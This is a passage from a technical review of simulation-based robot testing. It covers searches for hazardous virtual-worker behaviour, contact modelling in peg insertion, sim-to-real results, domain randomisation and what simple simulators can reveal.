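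| Worker can walk around the sensor mat and reach behind the fence | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 / 4 |
| Arm slows down for the worker but can still hit their head too hard | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 / 1 |
| Arm sticks out too close to the light curtain | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Entering one robot's scanner zone leaves a second robot running within reach | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 / 0 |

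In total, the tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs and the random search in seven. The tree search was also faster on average in every workplace, but the results varied widely between runs. For the head collision, the random search's standard deviation was 113 trials, almost as large as its average, so ten runs are too few to establish a difference there.

The tree search's one failure was at the sensor mat, where the program found a way around the mat that led to a collision below the force limit. This collision scored fairly well, so the program kept returning to it and never found the more forceful one nearby. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, had related problems when they trained a program to test a mobile robot's collision avoidance. The tests could lack variety, and the program could earn a high score through behaviour the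 testers had not intended.

### Searching for mistakes in the order of work

A 1.6-second trial is too short to show a worker forgetting a step of the job. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) therefore simulates a whole work cycle. The worker walks to a storage table, picks up a part, waits for a driverless cart to pass, walks back to the robot, puts the part down and waits again.

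The job consists of six steps, and each step can be one of four actions (walk, pick up, wait or put down), so there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences. The worker can also walk faster or slower and put the part down in different places. With only five values each for the walking speed and the part's two coordinates on the table, there are 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 possible behaviours. The researchers reduced the work in three ways:

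1. They rejected sequences that the workflow makes impossible, such as putting down a part before picking one up. This left 266.
2. They simulated the sequences closest to the normal one first. They measured the deviation as the smallest number of basic errors that would produce the sequence. A basic error adds, omits or replaces an action, or swaps two neighbouring ones.
3. They calculated the risk of each simulated sequence, then ran the riskiest ones again with different walking speeds and part positions to look for something worse.

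The risk measure r depends on the robot's speed, its distance d from the worker in metres and, if they touch, the collision force F:

- r = 0 if the robot moves more slowly than 0.25 metres per second.
- r = e^(−d) if it moves at least that fast without touching the worker.
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it touches the worker at such a speed, where F_max is the force limit for that part of the body.

A fast arm half a metre away scores 0.61, and a collision at 80% of the force limit scores 1.8. The researchers counted any behaviour above 1.7 as hazardous. They again built in deliberate flaws. The search found one hazard in which the robot hit the worker's hand just after the worker had put down the part, and another in which the worker and the cart collided.

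With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for a random search. With 300 runs, the guided search had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2), probably because it set aside 60% of its runs for the first pass. With 300 runs, the first pass could cover only 180 of the 266 sequences, leaving 120 runs for the closer look. With 500 runs, it could cover all 266 and leave 234.

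A variant that chose sequences for the closer look at random, weighted toward riskier ones, did worse than random search in both cases. Random search also drew only from the 266 possible sequences, so the comparison does not measure how much the workflow limits helped.

### How detailed the simulated person must be

A simple human model is enough to reveal some hazards. To show that a worker can walk around a sensor mat and reach the robot, the simulator needs the worker's walking speed and arm length and an accurate layout of the cell, but it doesn't need to model the worker's face, grip or muscles.

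Even a simple model can leave out dangerous behaviour. The virtual worker in the first two studies always walked at 1.6 metres per second. In the earlier example, someone hurrying at 2.5 metres per second would need a separation distance of 1.25 metres instead of 0.89. If the scanner allowed only one metre, missing the problem would be a coverage error, because no number of trials with the slower worker would reveal it. The work-cycle study varied the walking speed but did not include workers who stray from the expected path.

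*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of what a coarse model can miss. The researchers combined a simulator with a much simpler logical model, which records facts such as where the worker is and whether the robot is running. The logical model listed potentially dangerous sequences in less than a second, and the researchers then simulated those in detail. This combination found more hazards than searching in the simulator alone.

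But in the more complex of their two cells, the models often disagreed. Both classed 44 behaviours as dangerous, the logical model alone flagged another 39, and the simulator alone showed a hazard in 11. The logical model missed 20% of the 55 behaviours that were dangerous in the simulator. In some of these, a worker bending over the workpiece accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow, and the arm hit the worker on the head. The logical model was too coarse to represent this. Huck and colleagues caution that a simulator can differ from a real cell in the same way.

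Estimating injury requires a model of the body as well as its movements. A simple one treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a mass on a spring. If the arm has an effective mass m_r, the body part a mass m_h and the spring a stiffness k, a collision at relative speed v produces a maximum force of

F = v √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h).

The formula follows from equating the energy of the collision, ½μv², with the energy of the compressed spring, F²/(2k). Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a worker's torso at 0.5 metres per second, and the torso has a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The force is about 224 newtons. If the arm is carrying a 10-kilogram workpiece, the force rises to about 289 newtons at the same speed. The designers built this kind of flaw into the last of the six workplaces.

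The force also depends on the body's stiffness. If the torso were twice as stiff as the model assumes, the real force would be about 41% higher, which would be a response error. The formula also assumes that the body can move away, so it does not describe a hand trapped between a gearwheel and its housing, one of the potential hazards in the complex cell. Fischer (2025) studies such contact using biomechanical measurements as well as simulation in *Simulationsbasierte Sicherheitsbewertung leistungs- und kraftbegrenzter Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, a doctoral thesis on robots with limited power and force.

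Simplifying the worker's body can also cause false alarms. In the study of six workplaces, the virtual worker was too simple for the researchers to calculate the direction of impact reliably, so they used only the robot's speed. As a result, even an arm moving away from the worker could count as dangerous.

### Would a real worker do that?

A search that rewards danger may find behaviour that no real worker would show. The virtual worker in the first studies could change direction five times a second. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger adapted their search from a method for testing aircraft and cars. That method also rewards likely actions, but they removed this reward because they wanted to find even improbable hazards.

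The researchers answer this objection by saying that a person should make the final decision. In the study of six workplaces, the program saves each dangerous sequence so that an engineer can replay it and judge whether it is realistic. The researchers present the method as an addition to ordinary hazard analysis and say that it cannot prove a cell safe.

The guided search in the work-cycle study was also meant to favour plausible behaviour. It started with small deviations, since most real mistakes are small departures from the normal routine. This had a limited effect. With 300 runs, the hazardous sequences it found contained 2.6 basic errors on average, compared with 3.0 for the random search. With 500 runs, when the guided search could simulate every sequence, the averages were 3.2 and 3.1. Three errors in a six-step job is a lot for an experienced worker, though perhaps not for a new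 one.

An engineer's judgement can also be wrong. An engineer watching a simulation of the fatal accident described earlier, in which a worker walked into a running robot's area, might well have dismissed it as unrealistic.

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) measures plausibility instead of leaving it to a reviewer. The method trains a simulated person to make the robot fail, but penalizes movements that differ from normal ones. Without a penalty, the person does whatever harms the robot's performance most, while a very large penalty keeps their movements almost normal. Repeating the training with penalties of many sizes shows how badly the robot can fail at each level of naturalness.

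They tested this on a robot arm that scratches a seated person's itch. The robot succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with, but often failed when that person moved in slightly different ways that still looked fairly natural. Eight inexperienced users then tried the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, the search found worse failures than any of these people did. But the program measured naturalness against a simulated person, not recordings of real people. For a factory, engineers would need recordings of workers doing the actual job.

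Even if the hazards the search finds are plausible, their number does not show how often accidents would happen, because the search is designed to present dangerous behaviour much more often than it occurs in a real cell.

### Evidence from real cells

Huck and colleagues published four studies of virtual workers between 2020 and 2022, and none reports confirming a simulated hazard on a real robot. The studies show that a search can find flaws that somebody has built into a simulated cell, but not how many of the simulated collisions would happen in a real cell or how many real hazards the simulator would miss. One way to check would be to move a dummy along the virtual worker's path in the real cell and measure whether the arm stops in time.

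*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) analyses a dataset of people and robots working together in industry, and finds that the same scenario can lead to different hazards depending on what the person does. This supports simulating different kinds of human behaviour.

Developers have also begun to use generative models to create more varied tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses one language model to write unusual scenarios and another to criticise them before a simulator runs them. The simulator's results determine whether the first model writes similar scenarios or new ones. These scenarios arrange obstacles and targets for a mobile robot, so they do not address how to model a worker. *HRIBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robots that work with people,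 includes computer-generated human movement. Its developers warn that the simulated people cannot fully reproduce the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour, and that nobody should treat the tests as a real-world safety evaluation.

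## A robot arm that grips and fits parts

A robot that fits pegs into holes can work at the same bench with the same parts for months, so variability is low. The complexity is in the last few millimetres of each movement, where the parts touch. The gap between peg and hole may be a fraction of a millimetre, and whether the peg slides in or sticks depends on friction, the peg's angle and how much the gripper flexes.

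### How a physics engine calculates contact

At each time step, the physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion, looks for shapes that touch or overlap and works out the forces between them. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, give three rules that these forces should obey:

- Objects can push each other apart but cannot pull, and they push only while they touch.
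- Friction cannot exceed the pressing force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, μ. If μ is 0.5 and the parts press together with 10 newtons, friction can resist a sideways force of up to 5 newtons.
- When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the sliding.

Each contact point sticks, slides or separates. The physics engine cannot determine in advance which will happen, because that depends on the velocities it is trying to calculate, and the force at one point affects all the others. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that intricate parts can have 1,000 to 10,000 contact points per pair of objects. Engines save time by simplifying the contact rules, which introduces errors.

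The limit on friction is the same in every direction along a surface, so a diagram of the permitted forces forms a cone. Some physics engines simplify the calculation by replacing the cone with a four-sided pyramid, which allows up to 41% more friction towards its corners than towards its sides. *Dojo* (2022) explains that friction then no longer acts exactly against the sliding, so a simulated part can drift sideways when a real one would not.

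MuJoCo and Drake, two engines common in robotics research, relax the first rule instead. Sliding objects in these engines can repel each other before they touch, at a distance equal to the time step multiplied by μ and the sliding speed. With a step of 0.002 seconds, a μ of 0.5 and a speed of 50 millimetres per second, the distance is 0.05 millimetres. That doesn't matter when a robot picks up a mug, but it is more than the gap around a peg with 0.02 millimetres of clearance. Shorter time steps reduce the error. MuJoCo also softens every contact slightly to make the equations easier to solve, and Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification for the amount of softness.

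### How a small error jams a peg

Suppose a round peg of diameter d enters a hole that is wider by a clearance c, and the peg leans at a small angle θ, in radians. It can go in to a depth of about

ℓ = c/θ

before it touches both sides of the hole, at the rim on one side and at its own tip on the other. The line between these two points rises by ℓ over a width of about d. If the slope of the line, ℓ/d, is less than μ, friction at the two points can lock the peg in place however hard the arm pushes. Engineers call this wedging, and it becomes possible when

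ℓ < μd.

A 10-millimetre peg with 0.1 millimetres of clearance, leaning by 1.5 degrees (0.026 radians), touches both sides of the hole at a depth of about 3.8 millimetres. It can wedge only if that depth is less than μd, the coefficient of friction times the peg's diameter. If μ is 0.35, μd is 3.5 millimetres and the peg cannot wedge. If μ is 0.45, μd is 4.5 millimetres and it can. It can also wedge at the lower friction if it leans by 2 degrees, because it then touches both sides at 2.9 millimetres. An error of 0.1 in friction or half a degree in angle can therefore make a simulator show a successful insertion where the real peg wedges.

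Position matters as much. A clearance of 0.1 millimetres leaves 0.05 millimetres on each side of a centred peg. If the peg is off by more than that, it lands on the rim unless the edges are bevelled. If the arm keeps pushing, the peg may rotate in the gripper and tilt. The welding robot in the laser-tracker test missed its programmed coordinates by at least 0.5 millimetres, ten times what this peg allows. A robot that assembles parts must either have very precise equipment or sense contact and adjust the part's position as it inserts it.

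### Learning to insert parts in simulation

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues trained a robot to fit parts together by feel. They used a Franka arm, a common research model, with a camera on its wrist. The parts were round and rectangular pegs 8 to 16 millimetres across, gears 20 to 60 millimetres in diameter, and American mains plugs with two or three prongs. The pegs and gears had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres.

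The policies learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher score. With standard methods, they completed only about 12% of simulated insertions. The researchers made three changes:

1. They discarded attempts in which the peg sank more than 1 millimetre into the solid socket, and gave the remaining attempts less weight the more the parts overlapped. This stopped the policy from exploiting an error in the simulator. Policies that trained with only one of these measures, or neither, never exceeded 40% success.
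2. They scored each attempt by how far the peg's whole surface was from its final position. The best score that used only a few marked points gave 54.2% success.
3. They started attempts at random heights, some with the peg already partly inserted, and gradually removed the easier starts. Without this, success fell to 66.8%.

With all three changes, the policies inserted pegs in 88.6% of simulated attempts and gears in 82.0%. The real arm initially stopped short of its targets because of joint friction and imperfect compensation for gravity. The researchers corrected this by adding each command to the previous target instead of the arm's actual position, so small shortfalls accumulated until the arm moved.

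In the real insertion test, the researchers placed each part in the gripper and gave the robot a target position that was wrong by up to 2 millimetres in each horizontal direction. The robot completed 100 of 120 insertions and partly inserted the part in another ten. The partial insertions almost always failed because the part wedged, and the other ten failures were mostly due to the part slipping in the gripper.

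The real robot's overall success rate, 83%, looks close to the simulated rates, but the results differ by part. The simulated robot succeeded more often with pegs than with gears, while the real robot succeeded much more often with gears. The comparison is not exact because the simulated tests used smaller position errors, but it shows why success rates should be compared for each type of part as well as overall.

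### From 2023 to 2026

*AutoMate* (2024) extended this approach to 100 pairs of parts, and its policies reached at least 80% success in simulation on about 80 of them. In *Refinery*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2025) found that such policies tend to succeed from some starting positions and fail from others. The researchers continued training from positions where a statistical model's prediction of the outcome was least certain, which raised average simulated success over the 100 pairs from 80.5% to 91.5%. On the real robot, they also started each attempt from a position that had worked well in simulation.

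In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose ten pairs of parts with a simulated success rate above 99% and found that the rate on the real robot was much lower. They then trained a second policy on the real robot to make corrections using camera images and force readings. After half an hour of training per task, the real success rate rose to 95–100%, which meets the minimum of 95% that industry typically requires.

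| Test | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| *IndustReal*, pegs | 88.6% | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| *IndustReal*, gears | 82.0% | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| *Refinery*, ten pairs, before further training | 85.0% | 76 of 100 |
| *Refinery*, the same pairs, with both improvements | 97.5% | 97 of 100 |
| *Refinery*, an assembly with seven steps | 97.7% | 6 of 10 |
| *SPARR*, four pairs, before real-world training | Over 99% | 60 of 80 (75%) |

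The seven-step assembly shows how response error accumulates over a longer task. The real robot completed 65 of 70 steps, or 93%. At that rate, it would complete seven steps in a row about 60% of the time. The simulated result corresponds to a success rate of about 99.7% per step. Tang and colleagues attribute the real failures to parts slipping in the gripper, forces that displaced parts already in place, and 3D-printed parts that bent or did not match their drawings.

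Results also vary between laboratory set-ups. Two of the pairs appear in both recent studies, using policies trained by the same basic method. The policies succeeded in 19 of 20 real attempts in *Refinery* before further training, but in only 29 of 40 in *SPARR*.

A robot can sometimes learn to fit real parts by training only in simulation. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports 95.0% success over eight real insertion tasks with a policy that had practised only on a simulated hexagonal part. Its experiments included clearances as small as 0.02 millimetres. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), however, real success fell as clearances tightened, from ten out of ten at 10 millimetres to nine at 2 millimetres and six at 0.5 millimetres.

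A robot that keeps pushing on a jammed part can also damage it. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave their policies a maximum permitted force and varied the simulated physics during training. The policies could still push snap-fit connectors together and assemble a planetary gear set.

### When the objects change

The assembly policies worked with parts whose shapes the engineers knew exactly. A robot that picks up assorted objects also has to cope with differences in weight, size and surface. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a preprint from the South Korean company AgentAI, uses simulation to map where a pick-and-place robot starts to fail. The tests vary up to eight conditions, including the object's friction, mass and shape, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions. They run in two stages:

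1. The program runs 10,000 tests on each of two simulated robots. It divides the range of each continuous condition into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once, which spreads the tests evenly.
2. The program divides each range into ten parts and keeps those in which the robot succeeded 30–70% of the time. It then runs 10,000 more tests there with a simulated Franka arm, since conditions that nearly always lead to success or failure reveal little about where the boundary lies.

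The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of the first-stage tests and 63.9% of the second-stage tests. Kim then fitted a formula for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43. A 1-kilogram object needs 0.82 according to the formula, although Kim's text gives 0.62. Both robots succeeded less than 40% of the time with objects heavier than about 0.94 kilograms.

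Kim recommends operating above a friction of 0.49, the average value at which the arm succeeded half the time. That success rate is far too low for a factory, and ROBOGATE's own pass mark is 92%. Under the same fitted model, reaching 92% with a 0.1-kilogram object requires a friction of 1.11. For objects heavier than about 0.25 kilograms, no friction within the tested range, which ended at 1.2, would be enough.

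The extra tests improved Kim's prediction of failures only slightly. The probability that the model gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success rose from 75.4% to 78.0%.

The other robot, a UR5e with a suction gripper, never dropped an object in 10,000 tests. Drops were impossible because the simulator attaches the object rigidly to the gripper as soon as they touch. A real suction cup can lose its seal, so the result is not evidence of the safety advantage that Kim attributes to suction grippers.

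Kim also tested seven general-purpose policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. All seven failed all 68 scenarios, while a conventional program succeeded in every one. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in a different simulator. Kim attributes the drop to differences between the simulators, but the objects, scenes and camera positions also changed. The failures could therefore have come from the physics, the images, or a mistake in connecting the policies to the new simulator.

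Kim did not check any of these failures on a real robot, but proposes 500 real trials to do so. Until someone runs them, nobody knows how many of the failures are false alarms or which real failures the tests miss.

### Testing policies in generated video

General-purpose policies are hard to test in an ordinary simulator because somebody has to model every object and make it look realistic. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used a world model, which they made by adapting the video generator Veo 2 to robot data. The model takes the robot's current camera images and next movements and generates what the robot's four cameras would show.

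One study used a world model to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. People watched each eight-second simulated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The study also included more than 1,600 real trials for comparison, including those with altered scenes. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

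To test unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the scenes with real objects. For the best version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the new object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. This is weak evidence because the test compared so few kinds of change.

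The videos also revealed reasons for failure. When the researchers asked for an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

The researchers then looked for unsafe behaviour by giving the simulated robot ambiguous instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. Told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard, which could break the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved the same way. This is direct evidence that the model can predict real hazards, and the studies of virtual workers had no such evidence. But Choromanski and colleagues report only examples. They don't report how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real hazards the model failed to predict.

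The world model handles variability well because it can create a new scene from an edited photograph. It is much worse at simulating contact. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and the researchers say that contact with small objects remains difficult to generate. A physics engine is better at contact but worse at variability, so it is still the better choice for testing whether a peg will jam.

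### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

A simulator can rank policies in the correct order and still badly misestimate how often each one fails. Suppose a factory tests three policies in two simulators and accepts a policy only if it drops at most 3% of parts.

| Policy | Real drop rate | Pessimistic simulator | Optimistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| B | 5% | 15% | 0.5% |
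| C | 10% | 20% | 1% |

Both simulators rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of 1 with reality, so either would be good enough for choosing the best policy. But the factory would reject all three policies, including A, if it relied on the pessimistic simulator, and accept all three if it relied on the optimistic one. If it then installed C, the arm would drop 100 of every 1,000 parts instead of the 10 that the optimistic simulator predicted.

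The ten pairs of parts in *Refinery* show the same effect. Before the further training, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96, calculated from the published results. Yet one pair failed in 44% of simulated attempts and in eight of ten real ones. The real success rates are also considerably uncertain because each pair had only ten attempts. A policy with a true success rate of 74% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten.

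The *Refinery* simulator overestimated how well these policies would perform, while the Veo model underestimated the performance of the policies tested in it, so no single correction would work for both. Engineers can estimate a correction by combining real and simulated trials, but that correction may stop working when the policy or the objects change.

Rare hazards are even harder to estimate, because most failed attempts harm nobody. If a robot touched a person's hand once in 10,000 attempts, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no contact in 1,600 real trials. A simulator could miss this hazard and still predict the robot's overall success rate well.

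## A walking robot crossing a furnished building

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that policies for moving a four-legged robot through an unfamiliar office did better if they had trained in a simulator that left out legs, friction and momentum. The result is surprising because the robot seems to need a better simulator than an arm fitting pegs at a bench. Every building has different rooms and furniture, and the robot's feet hit the floor several times a second, so the simulator would have to handle variety as well as contact.

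### Training with and without legs

The robot had to reach a point up to 30 metres away without a map, using a depth camera and a running estimate of its own position. Once a second, the policy chose how fast to move forwards and sideways and how fast to turn. The researchers simulated the resulting movement in two ways:

- With simple motion, the program worked out where the chosen speeds would take the robot in one second and placed it there. If the robot would have overlapped a wall or a sofa, it stayed where it was.
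- With full physics, a walking controller turned the chosen speeds into torques at the leg joints, and a physics engine calculated forces and contacts 240 times per second.

They did this in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, for three robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' larger Spot. Both kinds of training used more than 1,000 detailed 3D scans of real interiors, so the room shapes and clutter were realistic and only the motion was crude.

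The researchers then tested the policies on 1,100 routes through 110 interiors not used in training. Policies trained with simple motion generally did better, even when the test used full physics. The A1's success rate with policies from iGibson was 62.1% after training with simple motion and 24.2% after training with full physics.

The full-physics policies were also at some disadvantage in this test, because it used a more accurate walking controller than the one they had trained with. The accurate controller was too slow for training. When the researchers repeated the test with the training controller, the simple-motion policies still did better, with one exception, the A1 policy from iGibson.

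In the real-world test, Spot crossed a 325-square-metre office lobby with its furniture arranged to match a scan. The researchers trained three copies of each policy, and each copy attempted the same five routes, for 15 runs per policy.

| Training | Success in the simulated lobby | Success in the real lobby | Close approaches per real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, full physics | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
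| iGibson, full physics | 20% | 67% | 12.9 |
| Habitat, simple motion | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Habitat, simple motion with measured errors | 80% | 100% | 2.8 |

A policy with a true success rate of 82% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 15 runs, so 100% is a generous estimate. The success rates are also a poor measure of safety. Truong and colleagues left Spot's built-in collision avoidance on, set to act at 10 centimetres, and counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. Even with the best policies, this happened two or three times per run.

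### Why simple training worked better

One cause was simulation speed. In Habitat, a policy for the A1 robot trained for 500 million steps in three days with simple motion, while another trained for 50 million steps in seven days with full physics. Simple motion therefore provided about 23 times as much experience per day. When the researchers tested both policies under full physics, the one trained with simple motion scored 12 percentage points higher.

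The other cause was overfitting, or learning habits that work only in one simulator. An A1 policy trained with full physics in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of tests there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The gap grew from 7.8 to 27.2 percentage points as training went from 12 million to 50 million steps. For the other two robots, it grew by less than three points over the same period.

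Overfitting also showed on the real robot. The simulated gait could become unstable at high speed, so the full-physics policies learned to move slowly. Spot walks steadily at those speeds, so it didn't need to slow down. The policies also got stuck around obstacles, which the researchers attributed to lack of experience. The simple-motion policies had both more experience and no simulated gait to overfit to, so it is hard to tell how much overfitting and inexperience each contributed.

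### The controller that made it possible

Spot comes with a walking controller that Boston Dynamics has tuned for it. When the policy commands a speed of half a metre per second, this controller places the feet, keeps the robot upright and delivers roughly that speed. The simulator could therefore leave out the legs. Truong and colleagues list this reliance on the controller as a limitation, since other robots' controllers may be less accurate.

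They also measured how far Spot strays from its commands by sending it random speeds in an empty room, one second at a time. When it moved in several directions at once, its forward speed was typically off by about 5 centimetres per second and its turning by 2.6 degrees per second. Adding random errors of this size to the simple simulator raised path efficiency, a score that combines success with the directness of the route, from about 83% to 89%.

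The researchers raised the simulator's fidelity only for where the robot ends up after each command. Modeling this takes an average and a spread for each of three movements. A realistic model of joint errors would need far more measurements, and the researchers doubt it would be accurate for movements outside the data.

They don't extend their conclusion to tasks that depend on the details of contact. A policy that moves the legs, or controls a hand manipulating small objects, cannot learn in a simulator without contact, and they call high-fidelity simulation essential for such tasks. They advise putting simulation speed before better physics for tasks such as navigation, where the policy can give high-level commands.

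### From minimal simulations to domain randomisation

Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed a similar approach in the 1990s under the name minimal simulations. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), he divided a simulation into the features that the desired behaviour relies on and everything else. The designer models the essential features reasonably well and varies them slightly between trials. The designer also varies everything else so much that a controller that depends on it will fail.

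In one of Jakobi's tasks, a small wheeled robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation had to accurately model how the walls and the light affected the robot's sensors. It did not need to model every collision with a wall accurately, as long as no controller could exploit the errors.

Domain randomisation applies the same principle to machine learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a program to locate objects in simulated camera images with random, often unrealistic, colours and textures. The program could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

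Engineers who want to train a walking controller, which does need contact physics, might use the method as follows:

1. They list the settings that they cannot measure exactly or that will change, such as the floor's grip, the robot's load and the delay in its motors.
2. They give each setting a range, for example a coefficient of friction between 0.3 and 1.0.
3. Before each attempt, the program draws a value for every setting at random.
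4. The policy attempts the task without receiving these values, and the learning program adjusts it to raise its average score over many draws.
5. The engineers try the policy on the real robot and change the ranges if it fails in ways that never occurred in simulation.

Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score R(π, ξ), where ξ is one draw of all the settings. A policy that works on thousands of different simulated floors has a good chance of working on the real one.

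### Where randomisation fails

The real value may lie outside the training range. A robot trained on friction between 0.3 and 1.0 may fall on a wet floor with a friction of 0.2.

Very wide friction ranges can also make a policy too cautious. At speed v, a robot that brakes by sliding stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, that is 25 centimetres if μ is 0.2 and 6 centimetres if μ is 0.8. A policy that cannot distinguish between the floors has to leave 25 centimetres everywhere, and may avoid gaps that are safe on carpet.

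Training for the highest average score can also favour a policy that is dangerous in rare cases. Suppose a cautious policy scores 90 on every floor, while a bold one scores 100 on 99% of floors but falls and scores zero on the slippery 1%. The bold policy averages 99, so training selects it unless the designers penalise falls much more heavily.

Drawing each setting separately creates a further problem, because real conditions often occur together. If 5% of floors are wet, and every wet floor is both slippery and shiny, the robot will meet that combination on 5% of floors. A simulator that independently makes 5% of floors slippery and 5% shiny will produce both together on only 0.25%. This is a coverage error, even though each setting has the right frequency.

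Randomisation changes only the settings that the simulator has. If the simulator models the floor as rigid, no friction value will make it behave like a loose rug that slides and bunches up under a foot.

### Which real faults appear in a simple simulator

Simple simulators can also help find mistakes in a robot's software. Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues studied 33 bugs from the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain, in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017). They concluded that low-fidelity simulation could reveal most of them. Only one needed high fidelity, because it depended on mechanical vibration.

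*Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from 228 fixed bugs in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for aircraft and ground vehicles. Ten bugs occurred only on particular physical hardware, and 22 depended on the surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing a plane to launch it. Many of the others were plain programming mistakes. In one, a drone told twice to arm its motors could not arm them again after switching them off. In another, a missing line of code made a parachute command spin a motor. Even a simulator with crude aerodynamics can reveal such mistakes, because it runs the same software as the real vehicle.

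More than a third of the bugs (81) appeared only under certain software settings. Testing more settings would therefore reveal more of these bugs than improving the simulator's physics would.

These counts probably overstate what simple simulation can find. Timperley and colleagues judged most bugs by reading the repairs and ran the faulty software in only some cases. They acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and fix, which would make them more common in the records. A count of bugs also doesn't measure risk, since 17 of the 228 affected only log files or status messages.

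Few studies compare simulated failures with failures in the field. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and classed 43 as work on simulated tests and 13 as work on real-world tests. LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, made one comparison by testing Oz, a farm robot, in simulation and in the field in parallel. According to the laboratory's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, the simulated tests matched most of the field failures and also revealed a previously unknown failure, which the manufacturer confirmed.

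But simple simulators can cause false alarms, as Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues (2020) warn. The simulator for Oz, for example, left out the engine's braking force, so the simulated robot briefly broke one of its requirements. False alarms were also a problem for *SaFUZZ*, a program that searches for faults in small drones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that when its developers tried to reproduce six simulated faults in field tests, only four recurred. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the failsafe, which takes over when something goes wrong.

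### Why developers distrust simulators

In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), Afzal, Katz and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers, about 85% of whom had used simulation for testing. But 28 had decided against using a simulator on some project, and 15 of them gave lack of realism or accuracy as a reason. One developer's model had no tyres, so it simulated cornering and braking inaccurately at higher speeds.

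Just as many of the 28 cited a lack of time or resources, so better physics would remove only some of the obstacles. It could make things worse for developers who already found simulation slow and expensive. Others wanted repeatable results. If the same test passes one day and fails the next, a developer cannot tell whether a software change fixed anything.

*Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (2021), a later account of the same survey, reports that 27 of the 69 developers who had tested in simulation had never tried to automate the tests. Distrust of the simulator was one of the reasons.

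### Searching for difficult rooms with ANYmal

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot's manufacturer, ANYbotics, adopted a program that designs difficult obstacle courses. The program starts with a simple scene, such as two boxes two metres apart. It then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles, runs the robot's software in each new scene, and favours changes that bring the robot closer to an obstacle.

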